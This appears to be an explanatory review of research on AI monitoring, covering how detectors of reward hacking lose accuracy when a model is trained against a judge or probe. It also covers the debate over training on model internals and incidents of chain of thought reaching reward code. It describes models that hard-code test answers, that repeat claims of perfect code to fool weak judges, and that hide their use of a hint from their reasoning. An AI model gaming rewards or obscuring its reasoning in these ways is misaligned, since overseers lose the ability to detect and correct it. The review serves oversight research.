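GLM 5.1 was more robust than the Qwen judge as a training detector, but it still lost accuracy on hacks the model had developed against the Qwen judge. A judge that works well as a training detector may therefore be a poor choice for checking a run trained against another judge.

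Using a different kind of detector helps less than expected. *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* tested this with Qwen3-8B on programming problems that the model could pass by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. The reward included a penalty from one of six detectors. Four were judges that used either a weak or a strong model and read either the answer alone or the answer with the chain of thought. The other two were probes that read a frozen copy of the model, so only a change in the text could affect their scores.

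Training against a probe made all the judges noticeably worse at separating hacks from honest answers, and training against the weak judges seemed to make the probes worse. The strong judge was very hard to evade, and training against it made most of the other detectors better. In the few cases where the strong judge scored hacks as slightly less suspicious, the other detectors also scored them as less suspicious. These results come from a few dozen runs in one environment, and the error bars are wide.

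In one run against a weak judge, the model learned to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The weak judges stopped rating the hacks as suspicious. The strong judge rated honest answers as more suspicious because they used the same language. With access to the chain of thought as well, its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes gave high scores to everything. The alarm rate therefore stopped tracking the hacks, both in the detectors that went silent and in those that fired constantly.

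Across the study, the suspicion scores of hacks usually fell more than the detectors' ability to rank hacks above honest outputs did. This is a good reason to reset a held-out detector's threshold using recent honest outputs before deciding that the detector has failed.

Penalizing a model's output can also make its chain of thought less informative. *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, a post on Drori and colleagues' paper, describes a test in which Qwen3-4B received questions with the answer in a hint. When training penalized the model for mentioning the hint in its output, it also mentioned the hint much less in its reasoning, but still used it. Two countermeasures applied together kept the reasoning about as informative as it was without the penalty, but the training reward fell almost to zero.

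In the Aether study, detectors usually got worse gradually, so a few checks with a held-out detector during the run could catch the problem before the end. But if the trainer changes the run after each bad result, the held-out detector starts to influence training too. The trainer can limit this by deciding in advance to respond to a bad result only by stopping the run, or by keeping another detector to use once at the end.

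### Should a model's internals stay out of training?

The correlation between detectors is also central to a dispute over whether developers should train on a model's internals. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that they should train only on a model's final outputs and never on the tools that reveal how it reached them. He argued that training on such a tool teaches the model to defeat it, so the developer loses the tool when it is most needed.

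A commenter under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* gave a more specific version of this argument. If training on behavior teaches a model to hide what it is doing, the developer can still check the chain of thought and then the activations. A developer who has trained on the activations and no longer sees bad behavior has nothing left to check. The commenter also worried that AI companies will use a technique that seems to solve reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem, when the companies should have to show that it doesn't.

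Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in the Aether study, wants developers to keep some test that they never train on, and to avoid training on anything similar.

Nanda answers that model internals can be tested in more than one way. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes, probes for other concepts, and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) may still work. All training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behavior, and Nanda sees no basic reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Nanda also doubts that there is much to lose yet, writing that "we don't have lie detectors that I trust." Showing that training hides something from a tool would therefore not be enough without also showing that the tool was useful.

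This is mainly a case for research. For actual training, Nanda would treat some uses of probes as riskier than others. Using a probe to stop a model from adding unnecessary error handling to its code seems unlikely to harm an audit for deception, but using one to prevent reward hacking is riskier because it might damage detectors of deception in general.

Another proposal, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* (2025), would allow the technique if companies run their evaluations on the version of the model from before this training and publish that version too. The concern is that repeated rounds of training act like natural selection, since each round removes the bad behaviors that the tools can detect and leaves the rest to develop. Evaluating the earlier version would show which behaviors the training had to remove, but not whether it removed them or hid them.

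Both sides would agree more if they knew how often other detectors miss the same behavior as the detector used in training. If other detectors catch most of what a probe misses, a developer can train on that probe and audit with something else. But if most detectors miss the same behavior, each one used in training weakens the final audit.

The evidence so far is mixed. New probes still worked after short training runs against refitted probes, which supports Nanda's view, but three held-out judges lost almost as much accuracy as the judge used in training. The Aether results also complicate the case for keeping internals out of training, because training against weak judges weakened the probes even though no probe was used in training. Leaving internals out removes one source of damage to a probe, but the developer still has to test whether the probe works.

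### What Anthropic kept out of training in 2026

The April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview gives unusual detail on which detectors were used in training. Anthropic did not train directly against its reinforcement learning monitors, its alignment audits or the monitors it uses after release. It also intended to keep the chain of thought and the activations out of training, but reported two exceptions. Filters that could read the chain of thought selected some of the data for supervised fine-tuning, and a technical error let the reward code access the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

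The held-out monitors still influence training indirectly, because Anthropic acts on the problems they reveal. To limit overfitting, it keeps three sets of data separate. When a monitor or audit finds a problem, staff build a simple test that recreates it and develop a fix against that test. The training data for the fix come from a third source, and nobody uses the original monitor to tune the fix.

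This addresses an objection that *nostalgebraist's Shortform* raised to Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4. If a developer runs the same tests on many snapshots and keeps adjusting training until one passes, the released model is certain to have passed. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing an audit. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 bad snapshots will pass.

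Separating the data doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz argues that staff who know what the final audit measures will tend to manage it even without training on it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (June 2026) raises the concern that the models judging Claude's alignment are very similar to the model they assess. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that even judges from different companies can share weaknesses.

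A held-out detector can also become a training signal by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts the 8% error as at least the second independent incident of its kind, and estimates that noticing it should have taken a few hours of work. One check is to read 100 random inputs to the reward code, which would almost certainly reveal an error that exposes the chain of thought in 8% of episodes. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding an earlier error that affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. Redwood Research also suggests an automatic check that changes only the chain of thought in a stored episode and tests whether the reward changes.

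In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the chain of thought had again reached the reward calculation, in at least 2.7% of episodes for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a Benzinga story carried by Webull, new controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%. Confirming that by random sampling would require checking about 3,000 episodes and finding no exposures.
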